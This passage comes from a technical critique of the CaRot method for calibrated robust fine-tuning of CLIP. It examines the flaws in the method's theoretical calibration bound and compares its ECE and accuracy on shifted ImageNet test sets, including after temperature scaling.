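- $\tilde{\Sigma}_{\text{ID}}$ is the covariance matrix of the standardized features, meaning that each feature has its mean subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation. The smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ is the variance of these features in the direction where they vary least. It is near zero if some feature is almost a linear combination of the others.
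- $\Delta$ is the best joint error, the lowest sum of ID and OOD errors that any single predictor in the class $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.
- The last term allows for sampling error. It shrinks as $N$ grows and is larger for a more flexible class, whose flexibility $d_h$ (the pseudo-dimension) measures.

Oh and colleagues take $x$ to be the output of CLIP's image encoder, a vector with 512 entries for ViT-B/16. They conclude that a model should have diverse features and stay calibrated on ImageNet, and they design CaRot's training loss to encourage both.

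For a linear classifier on 512 fixed features and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the square root in the last term is about 0.06. But this assumes that the features do not depend on the training images. In full fine-tuning they do, so the hypothesis class would have to include everything the encoder can compute, and the last term would no longer be small.

### How this error differs from ECE

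As in the two-part split of the Brier score, $c(x)$ is the actual frequency of label 1 among cases with the same forecast as $x$. Oh and colleagues define the ideal predictor $h_0$ as one that minimizes the calibration error $\mathbb{E}[(h(x) - c(x))^2]$. They then measure other predictors by their distance from it:

$$\varepsilon_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[(h(x) - h_0(x))^2\bigr]$$

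This definition doesn't pick out a unique $h_0$. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of image, one that shows a violin 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. A predictor that outputs 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second is perfectly calibrated, but so is one that outputs 0.5 for every image. Either could serve as $h_0$, and the mean squared distance between them is 0.16.

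The theorem makes most sense if $h_0(x)$ is the true probability of label 1 given $x$. In that case the error splits into two parts:

$$\varepsilon(h) = \mathbb{E}[(h - c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(c - h_0)^2]$$

The first part of $\varepsilon$ is calibration error, and the second is the error from giving the same forecast to images whose true probabilities differ. An upper limit on $\varepsilon$ is therefore also an upper limit on calibration error, which would not be true if $h_0$ were the constant 0.5. But $\varepsilon$, like the Brier score, also penalizes a predictor for failing to distinguish between images. The predictor that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of zero and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.16.

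The two measures also have different scales, because $\varepsilon$ averages squared gaps and ECE averages absolute gaps. In a binary problem, ECE is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Standard fine-tuning has an ECE of 0.2186 on the shifted sets. To guarantee an ECE no higher than that, the theorem's bound would have to be at most $0.2186^2$, or about 0.048.

### The inequality for classification error

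The theorem has a companion inequality with the same right side, which Oh and colleagues describe as a bound on OOD classification error plus the sharpness of the predictions. Its left side is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[(h(x) - y)^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[c(x)^2] - 1$$

"Classification error" here means the squared error in the two-class Brier score, not the share of wrong predictions. Sharpness, $\mathbb{E}[c^2]$, is higher when the predictor separates cases with label 1 from cases with label 0. The derivation starts from this decomposition:

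$$\mathbb{E}[(h - y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h - c)^2] + 1 - \mathbb{E}[c^2]$$

For labels of 0 and 1, the constant should be $\mathbb{E}[y]$, the share of cases with label 1, rather than 1, because the remainder of the Brier score is $\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)] = \mathbb{E}[c] - \mathbb{E}[c^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[c] = \mathbb{E}[y]$. The value 1 would be correct if $y$ were a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The inequality still follows from the calibration bound despite this error, since $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is at most 1.

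However, the corrected decomposition shows that the companion inequality adds no information about accuracy. Its left side equals the OOD calibration error minus the share of shifted images with label 0. When the two labels are equally common, the left side is −0.5 both for a perfect predictor (squared error 0, sharpness 0.5) and for one that always outputs 0.5 (squared error 0.25, sharpness 0.25).

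Minimizing the sum of squared error and sharpness would also be a strange goal, because sharpness is desirable. Moving sharpness to the other side bounds the squared error by the theorem's right side plus $1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[c^2]$. This added term depends on labelled shifted images, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The assumptions and their defence

The theorem assumes binary labels and covariate shift, meaning that the probability of a label given an image is the same on both distributions and only the mix of images changes. It also has three more technical conditions, which come from a result by Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*:

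- Each feature has the same distribution in and out of distribution (matching marginals), although the features may combine differently.
- The predictor is additive, $h(x) = \sum_i h_i(x[i])$, where each $h_i$ is any function of one feature.
- Every pair of features has a bivariate Gaussian distribution.

In the appendix to the CaRot paper, Oh and colleagues defend these three technical conditions but don't discuss the restriction to two classes. One could treat ImageNet as 1,000 yes-or-no problems, one per class, but ECE on ImageNet concerns only the class the model ranks highest.

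They defend the condition that the marginals are equal by arguing that features from the encoder's last layer overlap between ImageNet and the shifted sets. Overlap is much weaker than equality. Two Gaussian distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart overlap heavily but are not equal. An easy first check would be to compare each feature's mean and variance on ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, but their defence does not include it. The paper's own synthetic test violates the condition because it moves some of the feature means.

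Oh and colleagues argue that a linear classifier satisfies the additive condition, and that a light linear classifier on top of a large encoder is standard practice. The logits of such a classifier are additive in the features, but the softmax makes its probabilities non-additive. Suppose a binary classifier's logit is the sum of two features, and the logistic function converts it to a probability. The probability is 0.50 when both features are 0 and 0.88 when one is 2 and the other is 0. When both are 2, an additive function would have to output 0.88 + 0.88 − 0.50 = 1.26, which is not a probability, while the classifier outputs 0.98.

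Omitting the softmax doesn't solve the problem, because a non-constant linear function of jointly Gaussian features is unbounded, and the theorem requires values between 0 and 1.

To support the Gaussian condition, the paper cites results that infinitely wide neural networks are Gaussian processes, and it suggests that the assumption becomes more realistic as models get wider. But those results usually show that the outputs for a fixed set of images are jointly Gaussian when the network's weights are drawn at random. The theorem needs the features to be Gaussian when the images are drawn at random and the network is already trained. A network of any width could produce clearly non-Gaussian features if the images fall into distinct clusters. CLIP also rescales every vector to length 1, so each entry must lie between −1 and 1 and the features cannot be exactly Gaussian, though with 512 entries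 the approximation could still be good.

### From one distribution to another

The first half of the proof adapts a standard argument from domain adaptation, the problem of training on one distribution and predicting on another. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) restates a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and others developed. Under this bound, a classifier's target error is at most the sum of its source error, half a measure of divergence between the two distributions, the best joint error, and a sampling term.

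The argument compares $h$ with $h^*$, the predictor with the lowest joint error. If $h$ and $h^*$ are both accurate on the source, they must mostly agree there. If they also agree on the target, where $h^*$ is accurate too, then $h$ must be accurate on the target. The divergence term bounds how much less they can agree on the target than on the source.

Oh and colleagues apply this argument to squared distances. Write $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{D}}(h, h') = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[(h - h')^2]$ for the disagreement between two predictors. They measure divergence by the largest change in disagreement for any pair of predictors in the class:

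$$sd_{\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl|\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h, h') - \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h, h')\bigr|$$

Leaving out the sampling term, their derivation is

$$\begin{aligned} \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) &\le \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h, h^*) \\ &\le \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h, h^*) + sd_{\mathcal{H}} \\ &\le \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h^*) + sd_{\mathcal{H}} \\ &= \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + sd_{\mathcal{H}} + \Delta \end{aligned}$$

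The first and third lines use the triangle inequality, and the second follows from the definition of $sd_{\mathcal{H}}$.

### From divergence to a singular value

Nobody can compute $sd_{\mathcal{H}}$ without images from the shifted distribution, so the second half of the proof replaces it with a property of the training features. This is where the result of Dong and Ma comes in. They study how much the disagreement between two models can grow in proportion:

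$$\tau = \sup_{f, g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[(f - g)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[(f - g)^2]}$$

Their Theorem 3.2 covers the class $\mathcal{F}$ of additive functions. If the features are pairwise Gaussian in distribution and their covariance matrix is non-degenerate, models that nearly agree in distribution also nearly agree on any distribution with the same marginals. In the form that Oh and colleagues quote, the inequality is

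$$\tau \le \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde{\Sigma}_{\text{ID}})}$$

A short derivation shows what each assumption contributes. Let $f = \sum_i f_i(x[i])$ be the difference between two additive models, with every $f_i$ shifted to have mean zero. (A constant difference is the same on both distributions and cannot push the ratio above the limit.) Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[f^2] \;\le\; d \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[f_i^2] \;=\; d \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[f_i^2] \;\le\; \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[f^2]$$

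The first step holds for any sum of $d$ terms. The equality uses the matching marginals, since each $f_i$ depends on only one feature. If every $f_i$ is linear, the last step is the definition of the smallest singular value. For nonlinear $f_i$, it needs the Gaussian assumption. *Extreme Eigenvalues of Nonlinear Correlation Matrices with Applications to Additive Models* (2019) shows that, for pairwise Gaussian features, transforming each feature separately cannot produce correlations more extreme than the linear ones. A linear predictor would therefore need only features whose means and variances match, not Gaussian features.

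A two-feature example reaches the limit exactly. Suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 in training. One model outputs the first feature and the other outputs the second. Their mean squared disagreement in training is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. If the correlation under shift is −1, each feature has the same distribution as before, but the disagreement is 4, which is 20 times as large. The singular values of the training matrix are 1.9 and 0.1, so the limit $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is also 2/0.1 = 20.

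Dong and Ma illustrate the same kind of shift with a model that predicts lightning storms from weather data. The rainy season coincides with low air temperatures on the US west coast but less so on the east coast, even though both coasts have similar temperature ranges. They call their assumptions "stylized" and show why some such restriction is necessary. If the shifted data lie partly outside the range of the training data, some two-layer neural networks agree perfectly on the training data but differ greatly on the shifted data, apart from degenerate cases. The additive condition therefore can't simply be dropped to accommodate a softmax.

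To use this result, Oh and colleagues must turn a bound on a ratio into a bound on a difference. They assume that error is always greater out of distribution than in distribution. If two predictors disagree by $b$ in distribution and by a larger amount $a$ out of distribution, both between 0 and 1, then $a - b$ is at most 1 and $a/b$ is at least 1. The difference is therefore no larger than the ratio, and they replace $sd_{\mathcal{H}}$ with $d/\sigma_{\min}$.

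This step is valid but discards almost all the information. If disagreement rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the difference is 0.02 but the ratio is 1.2. If there is no shift, the difference is 0 but the ratio is still 1.

### Squared error breaks the triangle inequality

The first and third lines of the derivation are unjustified because they apply the triangle inequality, which holds for absolute differences, to squared differences. For predictions of 0, 0.5 and 1, the squared difference between 0 and 1 is 1, but the squared differences between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 1 add up to only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

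The error can make the intermediate bound, the one with $sd_{\mathcal{H}}$, false. Suppose all in-distribution images have a true probability of 0.5 and all shifted images have a true probability of 1, and the class contains just two predictors:

| Predictor | Output, ID | Output, OOD | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

B has the lowest joint error, so $\Delta$ is 0.3125. A and B differ by 0.5 on both distributions, so $sd_{\mathcal{H}}$ is 0. The bound would limit A's OOD error to 0.0625 + 0 + 0.3125 = 0.375, but that error is 1.

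The counterexample depends on the ideal predictor being outside the class. If $h_0$ belongs to $\mathcal{H}$ and is the same function on both distributions, then $\Delta$ is 0 and the bound follows from the definition of $sd_{\mathcal{H}}$ without any triangle inequality. The general case is also easy to repair. Since $(a + b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$, the same argument with extra factors gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) \le 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + 2\, sd_{\mathcal{H}} + 4\Delta$$

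A revision of the paper seems to have introduced the mistake. In an early version, Oh and colleagues used the absolute distance $|h_0(x) - h(x)|$, for which the triangle inequality holds. That version bounded OOD calibration error by the ID error, half the divergence between the two distributions, the best joint error and a sampling term, much like the bound that Zhao and colleagues restate. It had no singular-value term. It already included the companion inequality, but without the constant 1 that appears in the final version.

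The final version uses squared error because it fits both the Brier decomposition and the result of Dong and Ma. Oh and colleagues also wanted to avoid the divergence term because it requires images from the shifted distribution, which are often unavailable. Self-distillation, one of CaRot's main components, was already in the early version, so the singular-value bound can't have been the original reason for it.

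The older bound has a weakness too, because half the divergence, which lies between 0 and 1, is close to 1 when the class is flexible enough to tell the two distributions apart. Photographs are easy to tell from sketches, so the bound is probably not very informative for ImageNet-Sketch. But it could be informative for ImageNet-V2, whose images closely resemble ImageNet's, and it does shrink towards the ID error as the two distributions become more alike.

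### The right side is never below the number of features

Repairing the triangle inequality would not make the final theorem useful, as a simple check shows:

1. Every standardized feature has variance 1, so all $d$ diagonal entries of $\tilde{\Sigma}_{\text{ID}}$ are 1.
2. The singular values of a covariance matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is $d$. Their average is 1, so the smallest is at most 1.
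3. The term $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is therefore at least $d$. The other terms on the right only add to it.
4. Both $h$ and $h_0$ lie between 0 and 1, so the error on the left is at most 1.

For ViT-B/16, the theorem's upper bound is at least 512, which is uninformative because the bounded quantity cannot exceed 1. The bound equals 512 only if the features are completely uncorrelated. It is 51,200 when $\sigma_{\min} = 0.01$ and 5,120 when $\sigma_{\min} = 0.1$. The companion inequality has the same problem, since its left side can't exceed 1 either.

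The inequality doesn't depend on any of the assumptions. It holds for non-Gaussian features, non-additive predictors and any kind of shift. It also holds for zero-shot CLIP, a network with random weights and a program that assigns probability 1 to every image. The theorem is therefore true despite the false step in its proof, but it doesn't rule out any possible result.

Oh and colleagues list smallest singular values between 2.1 and 6.6 for their 1,000-feature synthetic test. A matrix with ones on its diagonal cannot have smallest singular values that large, so they must have scaled the matrix differently, perhaps by summing over examples instead of averaging. Even the largest value, 6.6, would give a limit of about 150.

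They acknowledge that the bound "seems quite loose" in high dimensions, but answer that their experiments support it. However, no experiment could contradict an inequality that always holds. Experiments can test whether models with larger singular values and lower ID error are better calibrated under shift, but that is a separate empirical claim.

Oh and colleagues also list conditions under which the bound would become tight:

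- The classifier's outputs match those of the best joint predictor.
- The classifier or the best joint predictor is perfectly calibrated.
- The number of training examples approaches infinity.
- The classifier is linear, with its weights pointing in the direction where the features vary least.
- The disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h, h^*) = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h, h^*)^2}{\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h, h^*) - 1}$$

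The condition on the weights is correct for the ratio that Dong and Ma bound, and the two-feature example meets it. But the last condition cannot hold for any two predictors that disagree on in-distribution (ID) data. For example, an ID disagreement of 0.1 would require an OOD disagreement of 0.01/(−0.9), or about −0.011, but the disagreement is a squared distance, so it cannot be negative. The formula comes from setting the difference $a - b$ equal to the ratio $a/b$, which is impossible when $0 \le a \le 1$ and $0 < b \le 1$, so no choice of model or data can make the two sides of the theorem equal.

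### A version that holds

Dong and Ma avoid the problem by keeping the ratio as a ratio. In their Proposition 2.1, $y(x)$ is the true value to predict, and some function in the class has a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ on an equal mixture of the two distributions. Every function $f$ in the class then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[(y - f)^2] \le 4\tau\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[(y - f)^2] + (8\tau + 4)\,\epsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$$

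The ideal probability $h_0(x)$ can take the place of $y(x)$. The best joint error $\Delta$ is twice the error on the equal mixture, so under the theorem's technical assumptions this becomes

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) \le \frac{4d}{\sigma_{\min}}\, \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + \Bigl(\frac{4d}{\sigma_{\min}} + 2\Bigr)\Delta$$

Unlike the printed theorem, this inequality can rule out a large error under shift, because its right side goes to zero when the ID error and the best joint error do. It is still very weak for a model of CLIP's size. In the most favourable case, the ideal predictor belongs to the class, the factor of 4 disappears and the features are uncorrelated. Even then, the bound allows the squared error to grow by a factor of 512 under shift, and the typical gap by $\sqrt{512}$, or about 23. Guaranteeing a typical gap of at most 0.1 on shifted images would therefore require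 a typical gap of at most 0.0044 in distribution. The four fine-tuning methods have ECEs of 0.038 to 0.088 on ImageNet.

Changing the sum to a product also changes the bound's practical implications. As printed, the theorem makes ID calibration almost irrelevant. With 512 features, raising $\sigma_{\min}$ from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the right side by 20, while perfecting ID calibration lowers it by at most 1. In the product, halving the ID error reduces the ID error term as much as doubling $\sigma_{\min}$ does, and $\sigma_{\min}$ has no effect if the ID error and $\Delta$ are both zero.

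### What remains of the advice

The core of the argument for non-redundant features is sound. When two features almost always rise and fall together in training, the data barely constrain how a classifier divides its weight between them. Classifiers that perform equally well on ImageNet can then behave very differently on images where the two features don't vary together. This resembles the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe, except that the directions that cause the problem are rare in the training data rather than absent.

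A larger $\sigma_{\min}$ doesn't necessarily reduce this risk. In the two-feature example, one could replace the features with their sum and difference, each rescaled to variance 1. The new features are uncorrelated in training, so $\sigma_{\min}$ rises from 0.1 to its maximum of 1. But a linear classifier can compute the same outputs from them, so its behaviour on shifted images need not change. The risk now comes from a change in the marginals, since the variance of the rescaled difference goes from 1 in training to 20 under shift. A penalty that raises $\sigma_{\min}$ helps only if the features it produces also remain stable under the shift, which no measurement on ImageNet alone can confirm.

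The smallest singular value also describes a worst case over all classifiers in the class. The predictions of a particular classifier might not depend at all on the direction in which the features vary least.

The advice to improve ID calibration is reasonable too, but lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity it bounds. Temperature scaling doesn't change the image features, so $\sigma_{\min}$ stays the same. For both zero-shot CLIP and Lipsum-FT, temperature scaling slightly reduced ECE on ImageNet but increased ECE on the shifted sets.

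## How does calibrated robust fine-tuning (CaRot) work, and how well calibrated is it?

CaRot continues CLIP's contrastive training on ImageNet, as FLYP does, and adds two terms to the loss. With ViT-B/16, it reaches an average accuracy of 62.55% on the shifted sets and an ECE of 0.0791. This ECE is the lowest among the five fine-tuned models that Oh and colleagues compare, but slightly above zero-shot CLIP's 0.0736. The theorem behind CaRot does not meaningfully bound calibration error, so the support for the method is empirical. Fitting a temperature for each model removes much of CaRot's calibration advantage but leaves its accuracy advantage intact.

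### The loss

Write $L_{\text{con}}$ for FLYP's contrastive loss and $W_v$ for the matrix that projects the image encoder's output into the space it shares with text. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,\lVert W_v^\top W_v - I \rVert_F + 1.5\, L_{\text{SD}}$$

The middle term is the orthogonality penalty. In ViT-B/16, the transformer outputs 768 numbers per image, and $W_v$ turns them into the 512 numbers that CLIP compares with text vectors. The penalty is zero when the columns of $W_v$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

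It is meant to make the image features less redundant, which raises their smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$. Suppose the transformer outputs only two uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1. If the columns of $W_v$ are at right angles, the two projected features are uncorrelated and $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1. If the columns are (1, 0) and (0.90, 0.44), the features have a correlation of 0.9 and $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.1.

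This only works if the numbers before the projection are not themselves redundant. An orthogonal projection does not always give features the highest rank that a projection can, although Oh and colleagues argue that it does. For example, if only the first of two numbers varies, projecting onto the first gives rank 1 and projecting onto the second gives rank 0, yet both projections satisfy the penalty perfectly.

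The last term, $L_{\text{SD}}$, is self-distillation. A teacher with the same architecture processes the same batch as the model in training, the student. For image $i$, let $q_i$ be the student's probabilities over the captions in the batch, and for caption $i$, let $r_i$ be its probabilities over the images. With a tilde for the teacher's versions,

$$L_{\text{SD}} = \sum_i \Bigl[ \text{KL}(\tilde{q}_i \,\|\, q_i) + \text{KL}(\tilde{r}_i \,\|\, r_i) \Bigr], \qquad \text{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_k a_k \log \frac{a_k}{b_k}$$

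The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two distributions are equal.

The contrastive loss and the orthogonality penalty are meant to reduce the bound's $d/\sigma_{\min}$ term, and self-distillation is meant to reduce its in-distribution calibration error term. This division of roles came late in the paper's development. A February 2024 version of the paper had no orthogonality penalty and gave self-distillation a weight of 1. When a reviewer asked which part of CaRot reduces the divergence between the two distributions, the reply in *General Response* was a conjecture that contrastive learning keeps the singular values large. The penalty first appeared in the version that Oh and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

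Oddly, they chose each weight using the quantity that the other term targets. They chose 0.2 using ECE on ImageNet and 1.5 using the smallest singular value. Neither choice used shifted images, so CaRot gained no unfair advantage on them.

### One training step

Student and teacher both start as copies of pretrained CLIP. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw 512 labelled images and caption them as in FLYP.
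2. Encode images and captions with the student, and compute the 512 by 512 matrix of similarities. A softmax along each row gives $q_i$, and one along each column gives $r_i$.
3. Do the same with the teacher, without computing gradients.
4. Add up the three loss terms and update both of the student's encoders.
5. At every 500th step, move the teacher's weights $\psi$ towards the student's weights $\theta$: $\psi \leftarrow \alpha\psi + (1-\alpha)\theta$.

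The momentum $\alpha$ increases to 0.9 over the first fifth of training. Ten epochs take about 25,000 steps, so the teacher is updated only 50 times. Even at a constant momentum of 0.9, the original CLIP weights would make up less than half of the teacher after 7 updates and about 0.5% at the end. The teacher is therefore close to pretrained CLIP for only a small part of training.

The teacher's extra forward pass should lengthen training by about a third, by the usual rule that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. The teacher is not needed after training.

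### Why a soft target lowers confidence on some images more than others

The contrastive loss alone pushes the probability of an image's own caption towards 1, however ambiguous the image. Setting the derivative of the contrastive and distillation terms for one image to zero gives the probabilities that minimize their sum. With a distillation weight of 1.5, they are

$$q_{ik} = \frac{[k = i] + 1.5\,\tilde{q}_{ik}}{1 + 1.5} = 0.4\,[k = i] + 0.6\,\tilde{q}_{ik}$$

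Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a violin and no similar instrument, and the teacher gives the right caption a probability of 0.98. The student's target is then 0.988. If the batch also contains a cello and a viola, and the teacher gives the right caption a probability of 0.60, the target is 0.76. Label smoothing would use the same target in both cases, such as 0.95.

Soft targets also correct for duplicate classes in a batch. In a random batch of 512 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 40% share their class with another image in the batch. The contrastive loss treats the other image's caption as wrong, while the teacher is likely to give both captions a substantial probability.

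The target for the correct caption is always higher than the teacher's probability for it. The student therefore tends to become more confident than the teacher, and updating the teacher from the student then makes the teacher more confident too. Updating the teacher less often slows this drift. When Oh and colleagues updated the teacher at every step in the February version, average OOD ECE was 0.1835, no better than FLYP's.

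Two reviewers questioned the novelty of CaRot because *Data-Efficient Language-Supervised Zero-Shot Learning with Self-Distillation* (2021) had already combined a contrastive loss with an EMA teacher, for pretraining. One difference is the order of the teacher's and student's distributions in the KL term. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the student's are 0.99 and 0.01, CaRot's order gives a loss of 0.78 and the reverse order gives 0.31, so CaRot penalizes this overconfidence more than twice as heavily. *General Response* reports an OOD ECE of 0.1558 for the 2021 objective and 0.0916 for the February version of CaRot. The order seems to matter a lot, although the comparison may include other differences between the two methods.

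### Self-distillation against label smoothing

To compare the two kinds of soft target, Oh and colleagues trained models with the contrastive loss and the orthogonality penalty, and then added either label smoothing or self-distillation. These are the ECE values:

| Test set | Neither | Label smoothing | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0651 | 0.0475 | 0.0470 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.1104 | 0.0726 | 0.0367 |
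| ImageNet-R | 0.0910 | 0.0526 | 0.0575 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.2459 | 0.1534 | 0.1240 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.2132 | 0.1533 | 0.0699 |
| ObjectNet | 0.2411 | 0.1993 | 0.1075 |
| OOD average | 0.1803 | 0.1262 | 0.0791 |

On ImageNet the two are equally well calibrated, but under distribution shift self-distillation gives a much lower ECE on every test set except ImageNet-R. It also raises average OOD accuracy from 59.60% to 62.55%. Higher accuracy explains only a small part of the lower ECE on ObjectNet, where accuracy rises by 1.6 points while estimated mean confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

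The February version also tested both kinds of soft target with standard fine-tuning, and there label smoothing won:

| Base loss | Hard labels: OOD ECE | Label smoothing | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (FT) | 0.2186 | 0.1147 | 0.1560 |
| Contrastive (FLYP) | 0.1831 | 0.1295 | 0.0916 |

Self-distillation is therefore not always better than label smoothing. With cross-entropy, Oh and colleagues used only an image encoder as the teacher, so they could distil only the probabilities of classes given an image. In the contrastive setting, they found that distilling in the other direction, from captions to images, improved calibration more, which may be why self-distillation works less well without it. With cross-entropy, self-distillation still gave higher OOD accuracy than label smoothing (60.54% against 58.33%).

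### Results on shifted images

The table lists CaRot's results on two encoders, with zero-shot ECE for comparison.

| Test set | ViT-B/16: zero-shot ECE | CaRot accuracy (%) | CaRot ECE | ViT-L/14: zero-shot ECE | CaRot accuracy (%) | CaRot ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0570 | 83.13 | 0.0470 | 0.0590 | 86.95 | 0.0349 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.0548 | 74.11 | 0.0367 | 0.0686 | 79.28 | 0.0634 |
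| ImageNet-R | 0.0541 | 77.71 | 0.0575 | 0.0339 | 87.96 | 0.0353 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0967 | 51.60 | 0.1240 | 0.0640 | 72.68 | 0.0732 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.0850 | 52.71 | 0.0699 | 0.1037 | 62.66 | 0.0914 |
| ObjectNet | 0.0780 | 56.60 | 0.1075 | 0.0852 | 68.05 | 0.1051 |
| OOD average | 0.0736 | 62.55 | 0.0791 | 0.0711 | 74.13 | 0.0737 |

CaRot is better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch with both encoders. The two are nearly equal on ImageNet-R, and CaRot is worse on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. These results are less likely to be due to chance because they are consistent across encoders, though several of the differences are below 0.01.

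CaRot's average ECE over the shifted sets is within 0.006 of zero-shot CLIP's on both encoders, and its average accuracy is 3 to 4 points higher. FLYP's average ECE on these sets is about twice CaRot's on ViT-L/14 and more than twice on ViT-B/16. Lipsum-FT comes closest to CaRot on ViT-B/16 and is better calibrated on ImageNet and ImageNet-R.

The comparison with zero-shot CLIP is less favourable on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur at five levels of severity. The February version gives averages for it:

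| Method | Mean corruption error (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 65.5 | 0.0621 |
| FT | 55.1 | 0.2034 |
| LP-FT | 53.8 | 0.1750 |
| FLYP | 52.5 | 0.1698 |
| CaRot | 49.4 | 0.1054 |

CaRot has the lowest error and the lowest ECE of the fine-tuned models, and its ECE rises more slowly as the corruption gets worse. But it is still much worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP. The published version shows its ImageNet-C results only as a plot, so it is hard to tell how much the later changes to CaRot narrowed this gap.

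In February, Oh and colleagues also tested the methods on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. They first trained every method on such images. Under the weaker of two attacks on ImageNet-Sketch, CaRot had an ECE of 0.1515 at 44.0% accuracy, and FLYP had 0.2375 at 41.1%.

CaRot's loss helps less when most of the weights stay fixed, because such light fine-tuning harms calibration less to begin with. *General Response* applies the loss to MaPLe, which trains only a small set of extra inputs to the two encoders. With 16 training images per class, the loss lowered average ECE on four shifted sets from 0.0972 to 0.0870, still above zero-shot CLIP's 0.0712.

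### What remains after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling lowers CaRot's ECE on ImageNet from 0.0470 to 0.0401 but raises it on the shifted sets from 0.0791 to 0.0931. It helps most of the other methods, so CaRot's lead shrinks:

| Method | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD ECE, unscaled | CaRot's lead | OOD ECE, scaled | CaRot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 57.50 | 0.2186 | 0.140 | 0.1259 | 0.033 |
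| LP-FT | 59.92 | 0.1468 | 0.068 | 0.0979 | 0.005 |
| FLYP | 59.40 | 0.1836 | 0.105 | 0.1217 | 0.029 |
| Lipsum-FT | 61.04 | 0.0914 | 0.012 | 0.0998 | 0.007 |
| CaRot | 62.55 | 0.0791 | | 0.0931 | |

CaRot's lead over LP-FT is too small to mean much. LP-FT has the lower scaled ECE on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, and its scaled values probably come from an older model than its accuracy. The scaled values for FT, LP-FT and FLYP also match those in the February version, where the temperatures are described as minimizing negative log-likelihood. In the published version they are described as minimizing ECE, so CaRot's temperatures may have been fitted differently from those of the other methods.

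Scaled CaRot is even slightly worse calibrated under shift than unscaled Lipsum-FT. Its accuracy lead of 1.5 to 5 points is unaffected.

The results on individual test sets suggest why temperature scaling hurts CaRot's OOD calibration. ECE rises on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, but falls on ImageNet-R from 0.0575 to 0.0437. A fitted temperature below 1, which makes the model more confident, would explain this pattern. Before scaling, CaRot would then be underconfident on ImageNet and ImageNet-R and overconfident on the harder sets. Its low OOD ECE would come partly from underconfidence that offsets the usual overconfidence under shift, as Minderer and colleagues observed in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent.

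If so, CaRot's mean confidence on ImageNet is between about 0.78 and 0.83, compared with an estimated 0.89 for FLYP. On ObjectNet it is at most 0.67, compared with 0.79. Roughly half or more of the confidence gap on ObjectNet is therefore already present on ImageNet. CaRot's confidence does fall somewhat more than FLYP's on unfamiliar images, but much of the effect of self-distillation is to lower confidence on all images, which temperature scaling could also do.

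CaRot keeps a small lead when the temperature is chosen in other ways. With temperatures fitted on noisy validation images, *General Response* reports an OOD ECE of 0.0763 for CaRot and 0.0822 for FT, the next best. CaRot's ECE on ImageNet is then 0.0521, about the same as FLYP's and much better than FT's. The February paper also reports results with a separate temperature fitted to each shifted set using that set's own labels, which nobody could do in practice. The OOD ECE was then 0.0596 for CaRot, 0.0687 for LP-FT and 0.0701 for FT, so CaRot keeps a little of its advantage even when every method's temperature is suited to the test images.

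### CaRot with WiSE-FT

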